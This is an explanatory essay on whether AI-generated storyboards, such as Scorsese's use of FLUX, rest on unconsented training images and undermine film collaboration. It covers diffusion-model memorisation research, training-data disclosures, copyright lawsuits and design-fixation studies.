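To generate a picture, the computer runs the process backwards. It starts from fresh noise at t = 1, uses the network to predict the difference under the user's prompt, takes a small step in the opposite direction, and repeats this until t reaches 0. In the example, if the computer had reached 0.5 at the halfway point and the network predicted −3, the computer would finish at 0.5 − 0.5 × (−3) = 2, which is the training picture.

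With more than one training picture, the network usually cannot identify which one is behind the noise. A second picture with the value 0, mixed half and half with noise of 1, also gives 0.5, but the correct prediction is then 1 rather than −3. If both cases are equally likely, the prediction with the smallest squared error is their average, −1. With a very large collection, the predictions reflect what many pictures have in common. The caption narrows this down, so a prompt for a snowy town steers the result towards what the network learned from pictures with similar captions.

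The company's founders were already using this method at Stability AI, where Esser, Kulal and colleagues tested it for Stable Diffusion 3 in *Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis* (2024). The method requires a very large number of captioned pictures. They don't have to come from the open web or be used without permission, but copying them from the web is the cheapest way to get them.

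### What the model keeps

After training, the developer can delete the pictures. The model consists of the network's adjustable numbers, or parameters, and the downloadable version of FLUX.1 Kontext has 12 billion of them. The company has not said how many pictures that model was trained on. If the number was a billion, the model would have 12 parameters for each picture, far too few to store them all.

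However, an image generator with this average could still store some of its training pictures. According to *Signed Rectified Flow* (2026), a flow model that fit its training set exactly would only reproduce pictures from that set. Image generators produce new pictures because they fit their training sets imperfectly, and they may fit a picture that appears hundreds of times much more closely than one that appears once.

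Researchers have recovered training pictures from Stable Diffusion. In *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* (2023), Nicholas Carlini and colleagues generated 500 images from the caption of each of the 350,000 most duplicated training pictures. They found 109 near-copies, or about one for every 3,200 captions, so copying was rare even among the pictures most likely to show it. The rate was higher for models trained on CIFAR-10, a research collection of 60,000 tiny images, 50,000 of them for training. They recovered 1,280 pictures from these models, though *Cyclic Denoising Reveals Ultrastable Memories in Diffusion Models* (2026) notes that this attack needed a known training set and several models.

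Developers can reduce memorisation by removing duplicate images before training, according to the survey *Responsible Diffusion* (2025). Esser and colleagues did this for Stable Diffusion 3, and Black Forest Labs says it does the same for FLUX. Removing duplicates may still leave traces of an image. *Reconstructing Template-Memorized Images from Natural Prompts* (2025) describes a picture that Stable Diffusion 3.5 no longer reproduced in full, but its output still showed a person in a recognisable pose from the original. No comparable test of FLUX.2 is known.

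Most storyboard artists probably have less reason to worry that an image generator will memorise their panels than that it will imitate the way they draw. A panel drawn for one film rarely appears online in hundreds of copies, whereas a famous poster or film still might.

In *Measuring the Success of Diffusion Models at Imitating Human Artists* (2023), Stephen Casper and colleagues prompted Stable Diffusion to imitate 70 professional digital artists by name, then used a separate image-recognition model to identify the artist imitated in each picture. The model was right 81% of the time on average. This shows that the imitations were distinctive, but an art director might still find them poor substitutes for the artist's work.

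FLUX.1 Kontext can also copy a style from a picture that the user supplies. Batifol and colleagues show it applying the look of one image to new subjects, such as owls playing jazz. In their human evaluation, only Runway's competing product did better at this task. A production could therefore upload an illustrator's old boards and ask for new ones in the same style, so excluding the illustrator's work from the training set would not fully protect them from imitation.

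### What Stable Diffusion learned from

Rombach, Blattmann and several colleagues developed the original Stable Diffusion before they founded Black Forest Labs. The model was trained on parts of LAION-5B, a list of nearly six billion captioned web images that the Hamburg non-profit LAION had compiled from a web crawl. Neither LAION nor Stable Diffusion's developers asked the artists for permission, paid them or credited them.

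The guild's first three charges are therefore accurate for Stable Diffusion, but the charge of secrecy is not, because LAION's list was public. Artists could search it for their own work, and some who later sued used the results as evidence.

The company behind FLUX has disclosed so little about its training images that it is unclear how many it used without consent.

### What Black Forest Labs has disclosed about FLUX

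On 9 June, the day of the guild's statement, the company revised its *Training Data Disclosure* (2026), which California law requires. In three paragraphs covering the whole FLUX family, the company describes a "proprietary mix" that includes data privately acquired from third parties, work by paid contractors, data from users, AI-generated data and its own material. It began collecting the data in about 2024. It names no supplier and does not mention copyright, although the California law says developers should summarise the data's copyright status.

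The European Union requires more of developers. Under Article 53 of its AI Act, the developer of a general-purpose model must publish a summary of its training content and have a policy for complying with EU copyright law. The European Commission provides a form for the summary and calls the form a "common minimal baseline" in its *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). Developers do not have to list individual works, so an illustrator cannot rely on a summary to find out whether a particular drawing was used.

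Black Forest Labs completed the form for FLUX 3, which it released on 16 July 2026. It reported more than a billion training images, and its *Template for the Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) gives these answers about where its data came from:

| Possible source | Used for FLUX 3? | Details given |
|---|---|---|
| Free public datasets | Yes | One example, Egocentric-100K, a collection of first-person video |
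| Datasets licensed by rightsholders | Yes | "Data access agreements" for images, video and audio, with no names |
| Other private datasets | Yes | Confidential agreements, with no names |
| Web pages crawled by or for the company | No | – |
| Customers' interactions with FLUX | Yes | Customers could opt out |
| AI-generated images | Yes | Output from FLUX.1, FLUX.2 and internal models |

Black Forest Labs' answer of "No" to the question about crawling does not rule out the scraping that the guild suspects. The form's instructions exclude public datasets that somebody else compiled, including those made from crawls of the web. The company could therefore truthfully answer "No" even if it had trained on pictures from an illustrator's portfolio that another organisation had scraped and put in a free dataset.

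The answer about public datasets is also hard to interpret. Developers must name any dataset that makes up more than 3% of the public data of a given type, and Black Forest Labs entered "N/a". If none of its public image datasets passed that threshold, it must have used at least 34, since 33 datasets at 3% each would total only 99%. That is possible, but the only public dataset it names is the video collection.

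The AI Accountability Lab, a research group in Dublin, grades these summaries. Its *FLUX.3* evaluation (2026) gave the company a B for transparency and a C for usefulness. It scored the description of private datasets at 36% for completeness. Any agreements with artists or picture agencies would appear in that description or under licensed data.

FLUX 3 came out six weeks after the video, so Scorsese could not have used it there. Even less is public about the training data for FLUX.2, the version that No Film School says he used. The European Open Source AI Index (2026) found no data sheet for the downloadable version of FLUX.2 as of April. FLUX 3 was trained partly on images that FLUX.2 generated, so it may have picked up patterns from artists whose work was never in its own training set.

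The company's research papers give the sources of some data, but not of the images used for training. Chefer, Esser and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Supervised Flow Matching for Scalable Multi-Modal Synthesis*, trained experimental models on an "internal research dataset" of 200 million captioned images and did not say where the images came from. For their sound experiments, they named the data source and noted its use of Creative Commons licences, which let people reuse work on stated conditions. Batifol and colleagues likewise said where they got the 108 pictures used to build their benchmark, which included personal photographs and public-domain images, but not where they got the millions of image pairs used for training.

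### The artists' lawsuit

Karla Ortiz, the concept artist who criticised Scorsese in the first days of the dispute, is a plaintiff in the first American class action against image-generation companies. She and other artists sued in January 2023. The defendants are Stability AI, Midjourney, Runway and the art-sharing site DeviantArt. The case centres on Stable Diffusion, an earlier model by the founders of Black Forest Labs, which is not a defendant.

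The artists say that the companies infringed copyright by copying their pictures for training, and that the models themselves contain copies. In August 2024, Judge William Orrick found the copyright claims plausible enough to go forward, but he did not decide whether they were true.

Judge Orrick has since postponed the main hearing twice. According to PayAuthors' *Judge Orrick pushes the class certification and summary judgment hearing* (2026), the parties will argue on 29 September 2027 over whether the case can cover a whole class of artists and whether the judge can decide it without a trial. No trial date is set. The artists asked for the latest delay, and Stability AI opposed it.

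Copyright claims are proceeding against all four defendants. Midjourney also faces claims under the Lanham Act, the federal trademark law, over its use of artists' names and the distinctive look of their work. The Lanham Act claims address style more directly than copyright does, because copyright protects a particular picture and not a manner of drawing.

In a newer case, EVOX Productions sued Stability AI, Runway, DeviantArt and the model-sharing site Hugging Face over about 104,000 photographs of cars. As PayAuthors' *Stability AI, Runway and DeviantArt move to dismiss EVOX's car-photo suit* (2026) reports, three of the defendants argued in October that training was fair use, that EVOX had sued too late and that the generated pictures copied only a photographic "look". An illustrator who complained about imitation would probably face the last argument too.

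### The studios' lawsuits against Midjourney

Disney and Universal sued Midjourney in June 2025, and Warner Bros. did the same in September. The studios' case is easier to illustrate than the artists', because Midjourney users could generate recognisable pictures of Darth Vader or Bart Simpson.

Midjourney must now give the studios' lawyers the kind of evidence that the guild lacks about FLUX. PayAuthors' *Magistrate judge approves a protocol* (2026) describes a court order of 29 September, agreed between the parties, that requires Midjourney to copy all the images and video used to train versions 4 to 8 into storage the lawyers control. A named person must swear that nothing is missing. The lawyers will be able to check the data, but the public may not see it.

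The case also involves storyboards. Midjourney wants the studios to reveal how they use AI. A judge limited the disclosure to uses that produce images or video for consumers, and Midjourney asked the court to lift the limit. According to Сизов (2026), the company argued that if the studios had built image models for internal storyboarding, this would show an industry custom of training on unlicensed work. That depends on what the studios trained their models on, because a studio that used its own archive would not need a licence from anyone else.

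*Midjourney strikes back* (Grant, 2026) reports that the studios' lead lawyer, David Singer, called the request a "fishing expedition". Сизов quotes him as saying that the studios only want to stop Midjourney from copying their films and shows, not to close it or stop AI. The guild could therefore welcome a victory for the studios but gain little from it, since the same companies might then train a storyboard generator on films and drawings they own.

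### Fair use in American courts

The companies' main defence in these cases is fair use, an exception that allows some copying without permission. Judges weigh the purpose of the copying, the nature of the original, how much the defendant copied and the effect on the market for the original. No American court has yet decided whether training an image generator is fair use, but courts have issued three important rulings on text.

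In June 2025, Judge William Alsup held in *Bartz v. Anthropic* that training a language model on books was fair use. IPWatchdog's *Copyright and AI Collide* (2025) quotes him calling it "transformative—spectacularly so" and reports that he compared it to human reading and learning. But he also held that Anthropic had no right to build a permanent library from pirated copies. Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion, according to *AI Copyright Law Shifts With Rulings and Settlements* (Mills, 2026), or roughly $3,000 a book. The authors had already lost on training, so their remaining claim was about piracy.

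Two days after Alsup's ruling, Judge Vince Chhabria reluctantly decided *Kadrey v. Meta* in Meta's favour. He agreed that the training was transformative but thought AI could harm authors by flooding the market with competing work. He ruled against the authors suing Meta because they had presented no meaningful evidence of this harm. Farella Braun + Martel's *Growing Momentum for AI’s Fair Use Defense* quotes his warning that "the consequences of this ruling are limited". In a July 2026 summary, the law professor Jorge Contreras (2026) read the opinion as meaning that such training is usually not fair use.

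Illustrators could use Chhabria's reasoning, because the freelance studies are the kind of evidence he found missing. The studies found less demand for image work once image generators appeared, but they do not show that any particular artist's pictures lost value. Alsup rejected the whole theory, comparing it to complaining that teaching schoolchildren to write well produces too many competing writers.

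The first appeals court to rule on AI training sided with the copyright owner. On 29 September 2026, the Third Circuit held that Ross Intelligence had infringed copyright when it used summaries of legal cases from Thomson Reuters to build a competing research tool. The court called it an "ordinary copyright case", according to Law360's *3rd Circ. Calls Westlaw AI Fight 'Ordinary Copyright Case'*.

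Reactions to this ruling followed the commentators' existing positions. *Fair Use Analysis in 'Thomson Reuters' Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* (Madigan, 2026) appeared on the website of the Copyright Alliance, which represents copyright owners. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) argues that the court misunderstood when a summary is too close to the underlying facts to be copyrightable. That objection would not help an image generator's developer much, because a drawing of a street is plainly creative.

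The comparison with Ross is still imperfect. Ross made a search tool that competed with the product it had copied. FLUX sells new pictures rather than access to existing storyboards, though those pictures may compete with the artists' future work. The ruling also does not bind the California courts hearing the artists' and studios' cases.

It is too early for anyone to say that American law forbids what the guild suspects, or for developers to say that the law allows it.

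### Britain and Germany

Copyright law is national, so the outcome of a case can depend on where a company trained its model. The photo agency Getty Images sued Stability AI in London over Stable Diffusion, but during the trial it dropped its claim about training because it could not show that the training had happened in Britain. Getty still argued that the model itself was an illegal copy. The High Court rejected that argument in November 2025 because the model did not store Getty's photographs, but the judge allowed Getty to appeal on this point.

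Getty won a limited victory on trademarks because early versions of Stable Diffusion sometimes generated pictures with Getty's watermark. According to Mills, developers cannot shift this liability to their users. The victory is little help to storyboard artists, who seldom mark their drawings with a registered trademark.

A week after the London judgment, a court in Munich disagreed about what a model contains. The German music-rights society GEMA had sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine songs that ChatGPT could repeat. The court held that the lyrics were "reproducibly included in the models" and that this counted as copying (translation from ChatGPT Is Eating the World, *World Map Copyright Cases*, 2026). OpenAI appealed.

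The two rulings applied different laws to different facts. In Munich, simple prompts had produced the lyrics, which was good evidence that the model had memorised them. An artist who sued Black Forest Labs in Germany would have a stronger case with a FLUX picture that closely matched one of their drawings than with one that shared only its style.

German courts have also been fairly lenient toward people who collect training data. The photographer Robert Kneschke sued LAION for copying one of his pictures while building a dataset. The Hamburg courts ruled against him, relying on an exception in EU law for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large amounts of material. Companies can also use a version of this exception, unless the owner has reserved the rights. Kneschke's picture agency had banned automated copying in its terms of use, but the appeal court held that the ban was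 not in a form machines could read at the time.

It is uncertain how far these rulings apply to FLUX. Black Forest Labs began in Freiburg, but on its EU form it names a San Francisco company as the model's provider and the Freiburg company as its European representative. It has not said in which country it copied the pictures or trained the models.

### Opting out

Under the EU exception, an illustrator who does nothing is treated as if she had agreed, provided the developer had lawful access to the picture. To refuse, she must attach a machine-readable notice, which is practical on her own website but not on a fan's blog that has reposted her drawings. Refusing later doesn't remove a picture's influence from a model already trained on it.

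The developer then has to respect the notice. Black Forest Labs committed to doing so when it signed the EU's code of practice. Asked on the form which measures it takes, the company answered only that its suppliers "implement a variety of measures to comply with applicable laws". It did not name any type of notice that it or its suppliers recognise, so an illustrator who wanted to keep her portfolio out of FLUX would not learn from this answer what to put on her website.

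### Models trained on licensed pictures

The guild wrote that generative AI can produce this kind of imagery "only" by consuming copyrighted work, probably without permission. Licensed models are the best test of the claim about permission. Getty Images (2026) offers an image generator built on a model from Bria, which describes its models as "rights-cleared" and "attribution-based", meaning they are supposed to trace which sources contributed to a result. If the companies' descriptions are accurate, developers can build a working generator with permission.

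That weakens the developers' position as much as the guild's. If licensing is possible, a company that copies pictures without asking is choosing not to pay for them. The comparison would be more useful if someone had tested a licensed generator and FLUX.2 on the same storyboard, since a model that could not keep a street consistent across panels would be a poor substitute even if it was made fairly.

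The guild may also object to training that a licence makes legal. A photographer who joined a picture agency years ago may not have expected that the terms they accepted would later allow AI training. Payment may be very small when an agency divides a fee among millions of pictures. Black Forest Labs reported that it had agreements with rightsholders for FLUX 3, so at least some of the model's training images were probably used with permission. The company did not say what share of the images this was or how much anyone was paid.

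### Whether "stolen" is the right word

The law distinguishes copyright infringement from theft because the owner still has the original. Critics such as Samuel Deats use "stolen" in the ordinary sense of taking something valuable without asking or paying. By that standard, "stolen" is a fair, if heated, description of how Stable Diffusion's developers got many of its training images. For FLUX, this is only a suspicion, so the guild was right to write "likely".

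Training on artists' images without consent can be unfair even if it is lawful. The digital-rights group EFF thinks developers have the better legal argument and should win the training cases, but concedes that creators "have a legitimate gripe". Developers often compare training to a student learning from other artists' drawings. The comparison shows why nobody should own a style, but a student does not produce pictures for millions of customers. An artist can reasonably object when a company needs her work to build a product that competes with her, even if a judge decides the company owed her nothing.

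Credit is the hardest of the guild's demands to enforce. American law gives most artists no general right to have their names attached to their work. It does forbid removing copyright information in some circumstances, but Judge Orrick dismissed the artists' claims under that rule. Law360's *Meta Staves Off 3D Artist's AI Training Suit, For Now* reports that another judge dismissed a similar suit against Meta but let the artist try again. Even a willing developer would struggle to identify the artists to credit for a generated picture of a street, because the method blends the influence of many pictures.

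Illustrators face a different obstacle to compensation, because a studio that employs them normally owns the copyright in their drawings. If Black Forest Labs trained on leaked storyboards from a Disney film, Disney would usually be entitled to sue. If Disney licensed its archive for training, it would not automatically owe the illustrators anything. Artists own the personal work in their portfolios, so a ruling for Ortiz could help them seek compensation for its use.

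Guild members would probably gain more from a clause in their next contract covering the drawings they make for films than from a copyright victory. It could require studios that license art department work to an AI company to notify members, as the writers' contract now does for scripts, and to credit or pay them.

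## Whether AI storyboards betray the collaborative nature of film

An image generator trained only on licensed pictures could still replace an illustrator in planning a film. The guild's charge that Scorsese betrayed "the collaborative nature of cinema" is therefore separate from the dispute over training images.

In the version of the statement that TheWrap reprinted, the betrayal is to think that guild members' contributions "can be mimicked or outshone by generative AI". Taken literally, this condemns a belief that Scorsese has not said he holds. He said that FLUX let him work faster without losing quality, which implies that its pictures were good enough for his purpose but does not imply that they were as good as a good illustrator's.

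Taken literally, the charge is also hard to reconcile with the guild's fear of losing work. If software could not imitate what illustrators do, producers would have little reason to replace them with it. The guild can reply that producers may accept a poor imitation because it is cheap. That fear is reasonable, but it concerns how people treat the artists, whatever they believe about the software.

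The rest of the statement suggests that this is what the guild meant. It described its members as people who have been "successfully collaborating with directors to visualize their films for decades", and complained that promoting FLUX bypasses their input. With the missing steps filled in, the argument runs as follows:

1. People make films jointly.
2. Designers and illustrators contribute ideas to a film as well as finished drawings.
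3. A director who generates a picture puts it in the place of their contribution.
4. A director who owes his films partly to such artists should not promote software that does this.

Hardly anyone disputes that a film takes many people to make, but the claims about ideas, replacement and what Scorsese owes are more open to question.

### What art departments contribute

The best-known case of a storyboard artist shaping a scene is the shower murder in Alfred Hitchcock's *Psycho* (1960). The designer Saul Bass drew storyboards that broke the killing into a rapid series of fragmentary shots, and the finished scene resembles them. Bass later claimed that he had also directed the scene, but Janet Leigh, who played the victim, denied it. Few people dispute that his drawings helped shape it.

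Scorsese has said that he modelled a fight in *Raging Bull* on the shower scene in *Psycho*, so Saul Bass's storyboards indirectly influenced one of his films. Bass and his wife, Elaine, also designed the opening titles of four Scorsese films, including *Casino* (1995). Title design is one of the crafts the guild represents.

Production designers have had a larger influence on Scorsese's work. Dante Ferretti designed nine of his films. For *Gangs of New York* (2002), he built more than a mile of nineteenth-century New York at the Cinecittà studios in Rome, modeling the Five Points slum on a George Catlin painting. A set that size affects the directing as well as the look, because it determines how far the camera can travel and what is in the frame when it turns. George Lucas visited and suggested that computers could produce such sets.

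Designers and directors settle most things in conversation, so it is usually hard to tell who came up with which idea. But these examples are enough to support the claim that art departments contribute ideas. The evidence is weaker for storyboard artists on Scorsese's own films, because he has drawn so many of the boards himself. An illustrator who has spent months working out action scenes with another director has a stronger claim to have shaped a film than someone who cleaned up Scorsese's stick-figure drawings.

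### Whether a film has one author

In the 1950s François Truffaut and other critics at the French magazine *Cahiers du cinéma* argued that the best directors are authors in much the same way as novelists. The American critic Andrew Sarris popularised the idea in English in 1962 as the auteur theory. Scorsese's reputation owes a good deal to it. People call *Gangs of New York* a Scorsese film and rarely mention its production designer, Dante Ferretti.

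Later writers tried to explain what would make a director the author of a film. V. F. Perkins argued in *Film as Film* (1972) that a director can be the author without making every part, because he can control how the parts fit together. If a designer proposes a narrow street and the director uses it to make a character look trapped, the effect is the director's. The philosopher Paisley Livingston similarly holds that some films have a single author because one person had enough control over the whole.

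Berys Gaut objected in 1997 that directors rarely have that much control. An actor makes many small choices of timing and expression that no director specified, and Gaut concluded that most films have several authors. His view leaves unclear which contributors count as authors, since caterers also help get a film made. Sondra Bacharach and Deborah Tollefsen proposed in 2010 that co-authors are people who have committed themselves to creating the work together, which separates them from others who merely contribute to it.

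On Perkins's view, generating a storyboard with FLUX changes little, because Scorsese still decides how the picture serves the scene. On Gaut's view, something may be lost, because the details that an illustrator chooses for a town are part of her share in the film. When FLUX fills in those details, that share belongs to nobody unless Scorsese or a designer later decides to keep them.

The guild's argument does not depend on Gaut being right, though. An architect may be the sole author of a building and still need engineers to tell her that a wall has to move. Scorsese could likewise be the only author of his films and still make worse ones if nobody in the art department had a chance to disagree with him.

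### "For them to build on" and the "private room"

In a written statement on Black Forest Labs' *Visual intelligence for cinema* page, Scorsese describes a collaboration in which he can share what he imagines with "the production designer, art designer, and cinematographer—for them to build on". If that is what happens, the generated picture gives the designers a starting point and does not replace their work.

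The list leaves out the storyboard artist. The production designer might ask an illustrator to develop the picture, or might decide it is already detailed enough. Scorsese's statement is therefore more reassuring for the production designer than for the illustrators.

In the video, Scorsese described the process differently. He said the idea would be "to make a film in your private room ..." and create the picture, which is "finally translated to 50 people on the crew", or a hundred. In this description, the director comes up with the ideas alone and then conveys them to the crew. However, TheWrap's quotation omits some words in the middle, and "in a way" suggests that he was speaking loosely.

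Directors have always done part of their planning alone, and Scorsese did so with a pencil long before he used FLUX. But when he draws a stick figure, he still has to consult a designer before anyone builds a street. Govaere warned that a polished picture can look like a decision already made.

The two remarks are compatible if Scorsese makes the first picture alone and his designers are then free to change it. Chapman's memories of *Taxi Driver* suggest that Scorsese has left room for other people's ideas before. A fair test would be whether he would listen if a production designer told him that the town should not look medieval at all.

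Video games have a similar handover, in which writers give visual designers documents that combine text with reference pictures, and the designers turn these into images over several rounds of revision. *Generative AI as a Mediator in Creator Collaboration* (Kim, Kim and Choi, 2026) studied ten game writers and ten visual designers in South Korea through interviews and workshops in which participants tried AI tools and imagined how such tools might act as a go-between.

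The 20 participants hoped that AI would help each side understand the other's work and make it less stressful to deal with people from a different background, but they also worried that colleagues would talk to one another less. These are expectations, not measurements of what happened on a project. Still, the worry points to a drawback missing from Scorsese's case for clearer communication. An illustrator who does not understand a director's description has to ask about it, and her question may lead the director to a better idea, but she may never ask if the first picture is clear enough.

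### What Scorsese owes his designers

Betrayal requires a relationship and a failure to honour it, which is why the guild began by recalling the artists who helped Scorsese "create his most memorable works". A first-time director who promoted FLUX might harm illustrators just as much, but could hardly betray people he had never worked with.

Producers have already paid Scorsese's storyboard artists, and gratitude does not usually oblige a director to avoid new tools for the rest of his career. If it did, Scorsese would have wronged make-up artists by using digital de-aging on *The Irishman*. It is easier to defend a smaller duty to consult former colleagues before publicly recommending software for their work. Neither Scorsese nor the guild has mentioned any such consultation, and the reported call to Lipton came only after the guild had attacked Scorsese.

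### What designers do after seeing a picture

Psychologists and design researchers use the term design fixation for the tendency to stick to an example or an early idea without noticing. If a polished picture from the director has this effect, designers could propose fewer ideas even when they are free to propose anything.

*The Effects of Generative AI on Design Fixation and Divergent Thinking* (Wadinambiarachchi, Kelly and colleagues, 2024) reports the most relevant experiment. The researchers asked 60 people with some experience of visual design to spend 20 minutes sketching as many different ideas as possible for a chatbot's on-screen avatar. Everyone first saw the same example, a cute robot with 14 countable features. A third of the participants then worked without help, a third could search Google Images, and a third could use the image generator Midjourney. Two raters who did not know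 the purpose of the experiment counted how many of the robot's features reappeared in each sketch.

A typical participant copied about 3.3 features per sketch with no help, 4.6 with Google Images and 4.9 with Midjourney, according to estimates converted from the statistical model's scale. The evidence that Midjourney increased copying is strong. But the difference between Midjourney and Google Images is very small compared with the uncertainty in both estimates, so most of the effect may come from looking at pictures of any kind.

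The other results were weaker. The researchers estimated a 76% probability that Midjourney reduced the number of sketches and an 86% probability that it reduced their variety. Google Images probably reduced the number of sketches by more. The researchers measured originality by how few other participants had the same kind of idea. Midjourney lowered it by about 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1, which they called negligible.

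The prompts participants wrote partly explain the copying. Of the 117 prompts, 44% contained a word taken from the instructions, such as "kind" or "intelligent", and 44% of the generated pictures were humanoid robots much like the example. Sketches also tended to share more features with the example when the pictures generated just before them did. One participant said, "I would just kind of copy it and then tweak it".

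Some people moved away from the robot but then fixated on another idea, which the researchers call fixation displacement. One entered the prompt "goddess", drew a woman's face, then made three similar sketches that closely followed Midjourney's pictures. Another participant started with dragons, moved on to a robot based on Einstein and ended with an abstract design unlike any of them, so using the software did not always lead to fixation.

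### How far this applies to a film crew

The experiment differs from Scorsese's case in that the participants with Midjourney generated their own pictures, while a production designer would receive one from the director. The robot example is a closer parallel, but every participant saw it, so the experiment cannot measure its effect.

In a study published in 1991, David Jansson and Steven Smith gave some designers a problem with an example solution, and gave others only the problem. As Wadinambiarachchi and colleagues describe it, both groups produced a similar number of designs, but those who had seen the example stayed closer to it. Later researchers have repeated or adapted the experiment many times. An early picture can therefore narrow what designers propose, even if an illustrator made it.

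Polish may make this worse, but that is less certain. Wadinambiarachchi and colleagues cite earlier work in which abstract or half-finished examples led people to more varied ideas. They suspect that Midjourney's rich detail encouraged copying, but they did not compare polished generated pictures with rough ones. The wider evidence on AI is also mixed. *Inkspire* (2025) describes DesignAID, a program built to show people diverse ideas. Users found it more inspiring than search tools but rated its ideas as less valuable.

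In film, fixation is also harder to distinguish from good work. The participants were supposed to think of different avatars, so every repeated feature counted against them, but a production designer who keeps Scorsese's snow is following his wishes. Copying does harm only when it preserves something he never cared about, such as a roofline that FLUX happened to add.

A film crew may be less prone to fixation than the participants, who averaged 26 years old and had 20 minutes. Production designers have weeks, and their research, budgets and locations force them to reconsider. But the participants' example came from a stranger, while production designers get the picture of the town from the director who hired them, Martin Scorsese. Few people would tell him on the first day that the street in his picture is wrong. The effect on film designers is probably real, but no experiment has measured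 its size.

There are easy ways to reduce it. Scorsese could ask his designer for ideas before showing the picture, say which parts matter to him, or show three quite different towns. Software can also add variety. *FocusGen* (2026) presents a program in which simulated people with different backgrounds and tastes each generate a picture, and designers found the wider range of options useful. But such software would hardly satisfy the guild, because offering a different point of view is part of its members' job.

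### Whether films would start to look alike

A director might get a better storyboard from FLUX even as films as a whole become less varied. If hundreds of directors asked the same software for a wintry town, each might be pleased with the result, but audiences would keep seeing the same town.

*Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks* (2026) found this pattern in other creative tasks. AI help improved individual results and reduced effort, but variety across the group fell as more people used the same AI system. Groups kept more variety when people worked with the AI in smaller steps and when the AI systems differed.

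Human examples can also make designs less original. *Innovating with Generative AI* (2026) reviews studies of online design contests, where designers who could see the leading entries produced better but much less original work, on average, than those who could not. Film designers have always looked at one another's films, so some of the sameness that critics might blame on image generators would exist anyway.

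The timing of AI use appears to matter most. *One Tool, One Taste?* (2026), a study of websites made with AI, summarises research which found that results become more alike when people use AI to come up with ideas, but largely not when they have the ideas first and use AI to refine them. Scorsese seems to be at less risk of this because he had imagined the town before anyone typed a prompt, but his production designer would see the generated picture before she had proposed anything.

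In the writing experiments reported in *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI* (2026), participants moved further from the AI's initial suggestions as they worked, and recovered much, though not all, of the lost variety. A film's design goes through far more revision than a short piece of writing, which is a reason to expect finished films to look less alike than their first storyboards, provided someone has the time and authority to revise them.

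### Where other filmmakers draw the line

The simplest position is to reject AI altogether, as Guillermo del Toro and Seth Rogen have, according to TheWrap. Neither makes an exception for storyboards. Such a director is the safest kind for an illustrator to work for, and she does not have to find out how he used a picture.

Darren Aronofsky has gone much further than Scorsese in using AI. In 2025 he founded Primordial Soup, a studio that makes films with Google DeepMind's video generators. Its first release, the short film *Ancestra*, combined actors with generated footage. The Playlist describes his and Doug Liman's AI projects as a step beyond Scorsese's. Steven Soderbergh has also been open about using AI in his filmmaking, according to FutureParty.

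At a CNBC conference in November 2024, Ben Affleck predicted that AI would take over the more laborious, less creative and more expensive parts of filmmaking, but would not replace the people who make artistic choices. Many directors would probably agree in principle, but someone still has to decide which jobs are less creative. A producer may see a storyboard as laborious drawing even though the artist chose where to put the camera.

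Demi Moore, a member of the Cannes jury in May 2026, said that resisting AI "is a battle that we will lose" and that looking for ways to work with it was more valuable. She may be right that AI will spread, but the guild can accept this and still bargain over who operates the software and who gets paid. Calling resistance hopeless also tends to weaken it, which is close to Riley's objection to Scorsese's endorsement.

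The producer Kathleen Kennedy brought together Oscar winners, actors, studio executives and technology companies for private talks to seek a common position on AI. Their first public framework, published in August 2026, favours AI under human control. Rushfield (2026), who took part, reported the plan in *First Look*. Scorsese's storyboards would seem to meet the standard of human control easily, because he described the pictures and judged the results. But a director can meet that standard and still take work away from an illustrator by using an image generator.

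### *The Brutalist* and the Academy's rules

The dispute over *The Brutalist* (2024), Brady Corbet's film about a fictional Hungarian architect named László Tóth, was partly about images that audiences could see. According to the RedShark News article *The Academy of Motion Picture Arts and Sciences clarifies the use of AI in the Oscars*, it began with an interview the site had published, in which the film's editor, Dávid Jancsó, described using AI to clean up audio and generate some visual content. Fennessey describes the disputed images as blueprint illustrations representing Tóth's work.

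Corbet replied in a statement to Deadline that the production designer, Judy Becker, and her team had not used AI to create any of the buildings, and that artists had drawn the images by hand. The exception, he said, was a memorial video in the background of one shot, for which the editing team had made pictures meant to look like poor digital renderings from about 1980.

His defence accepted much of the guild's later argument, since he treated hand drawing by the art department as worth insisting on. Critics attacked the film over generated pictures as well as the AI work on its audio, although the exception he described, a video in the background of one shot, can have taken very little work away from a graphic artist. Generated storyboards for an entire film could take weeks of work away from an illustrator without any viewer noticing.

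Despite the row, Adrien Brody won the Academy Award for best actor for the film, in which AI had refined his Hungarian pronunciation. IBC reports that the Academy of Motion Picture Arts and Sciences announced its first guidance on AI on 21 April 2025. Under the Academy's *Awards Rules and Campaign Promotional Regulations Approved for 98th Oscars*, AI tools "neither help nor harm the chances of achieving a nomination", and voters should consider how far "a human was at the heart of the creative authorship".

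The Academy tightened the rules a year later. Its *Awards Rules and Campaign Promotional Regulations Approved for 99th Oscars* (2026) limits acting awards to roles "demonstrably performed by humans with their consent" and requires screenplays to be human-authored. The Academy may also ask a production for more information about its use of generative AI. Creative Bloq's *Does the Oscars' AI ban really mean anything?* points out that the bans cover only acting and writing, so a film can still use generated visual effects.

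The Academy gave production design no such protection. A film planned with FLUX can compete for every award, including best production design, although Academy members may count the software against it when they judge how much of the work was human. These rules apply to films released in 2026. *What Happens at Night* is due in late 2027, so it will compete under rules the Academy has not yet published.

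The Academy's general guidance also sets a different standard from the one the guild is defending. It requires "a human" to have been at the heart of the authorship, and one director working alone with an image generator could meet that requirement. Actors and writers have a rule that requires a person to do their particular job, but illustrators and production designers have only the general guidance.

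### Whether it is enough to keep AI in planning

FutureParty notes that Scorsese has not announced any plan to put generated images in a film. Many people would regard this as a sensible limit. It means viewers will see real actors on sets that people built, and it leaves most of the camera crew's work unchanged.

For the guild, allowing AI only before filming puts the limit in the wrong place. A rule against AI in the finished film protects scenic artists, whose painted walls appear on screen, but not illustrators and set designers, whose job is planning and whose storyboards and plans almost never do. A director who promises to use AI only before filming may even have singled out their jobs as the acceptable ones to automate.

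A more useful limit would depend, like the question of fairness, on what happens to the picture next. The guild's complaint about collaboration is justified if the picture goes straight to the cinematographer and the construction crew as the agreed design, but it has little basis if a production designer questions the town's layout and has an illustrator redraw the street from the set plans.

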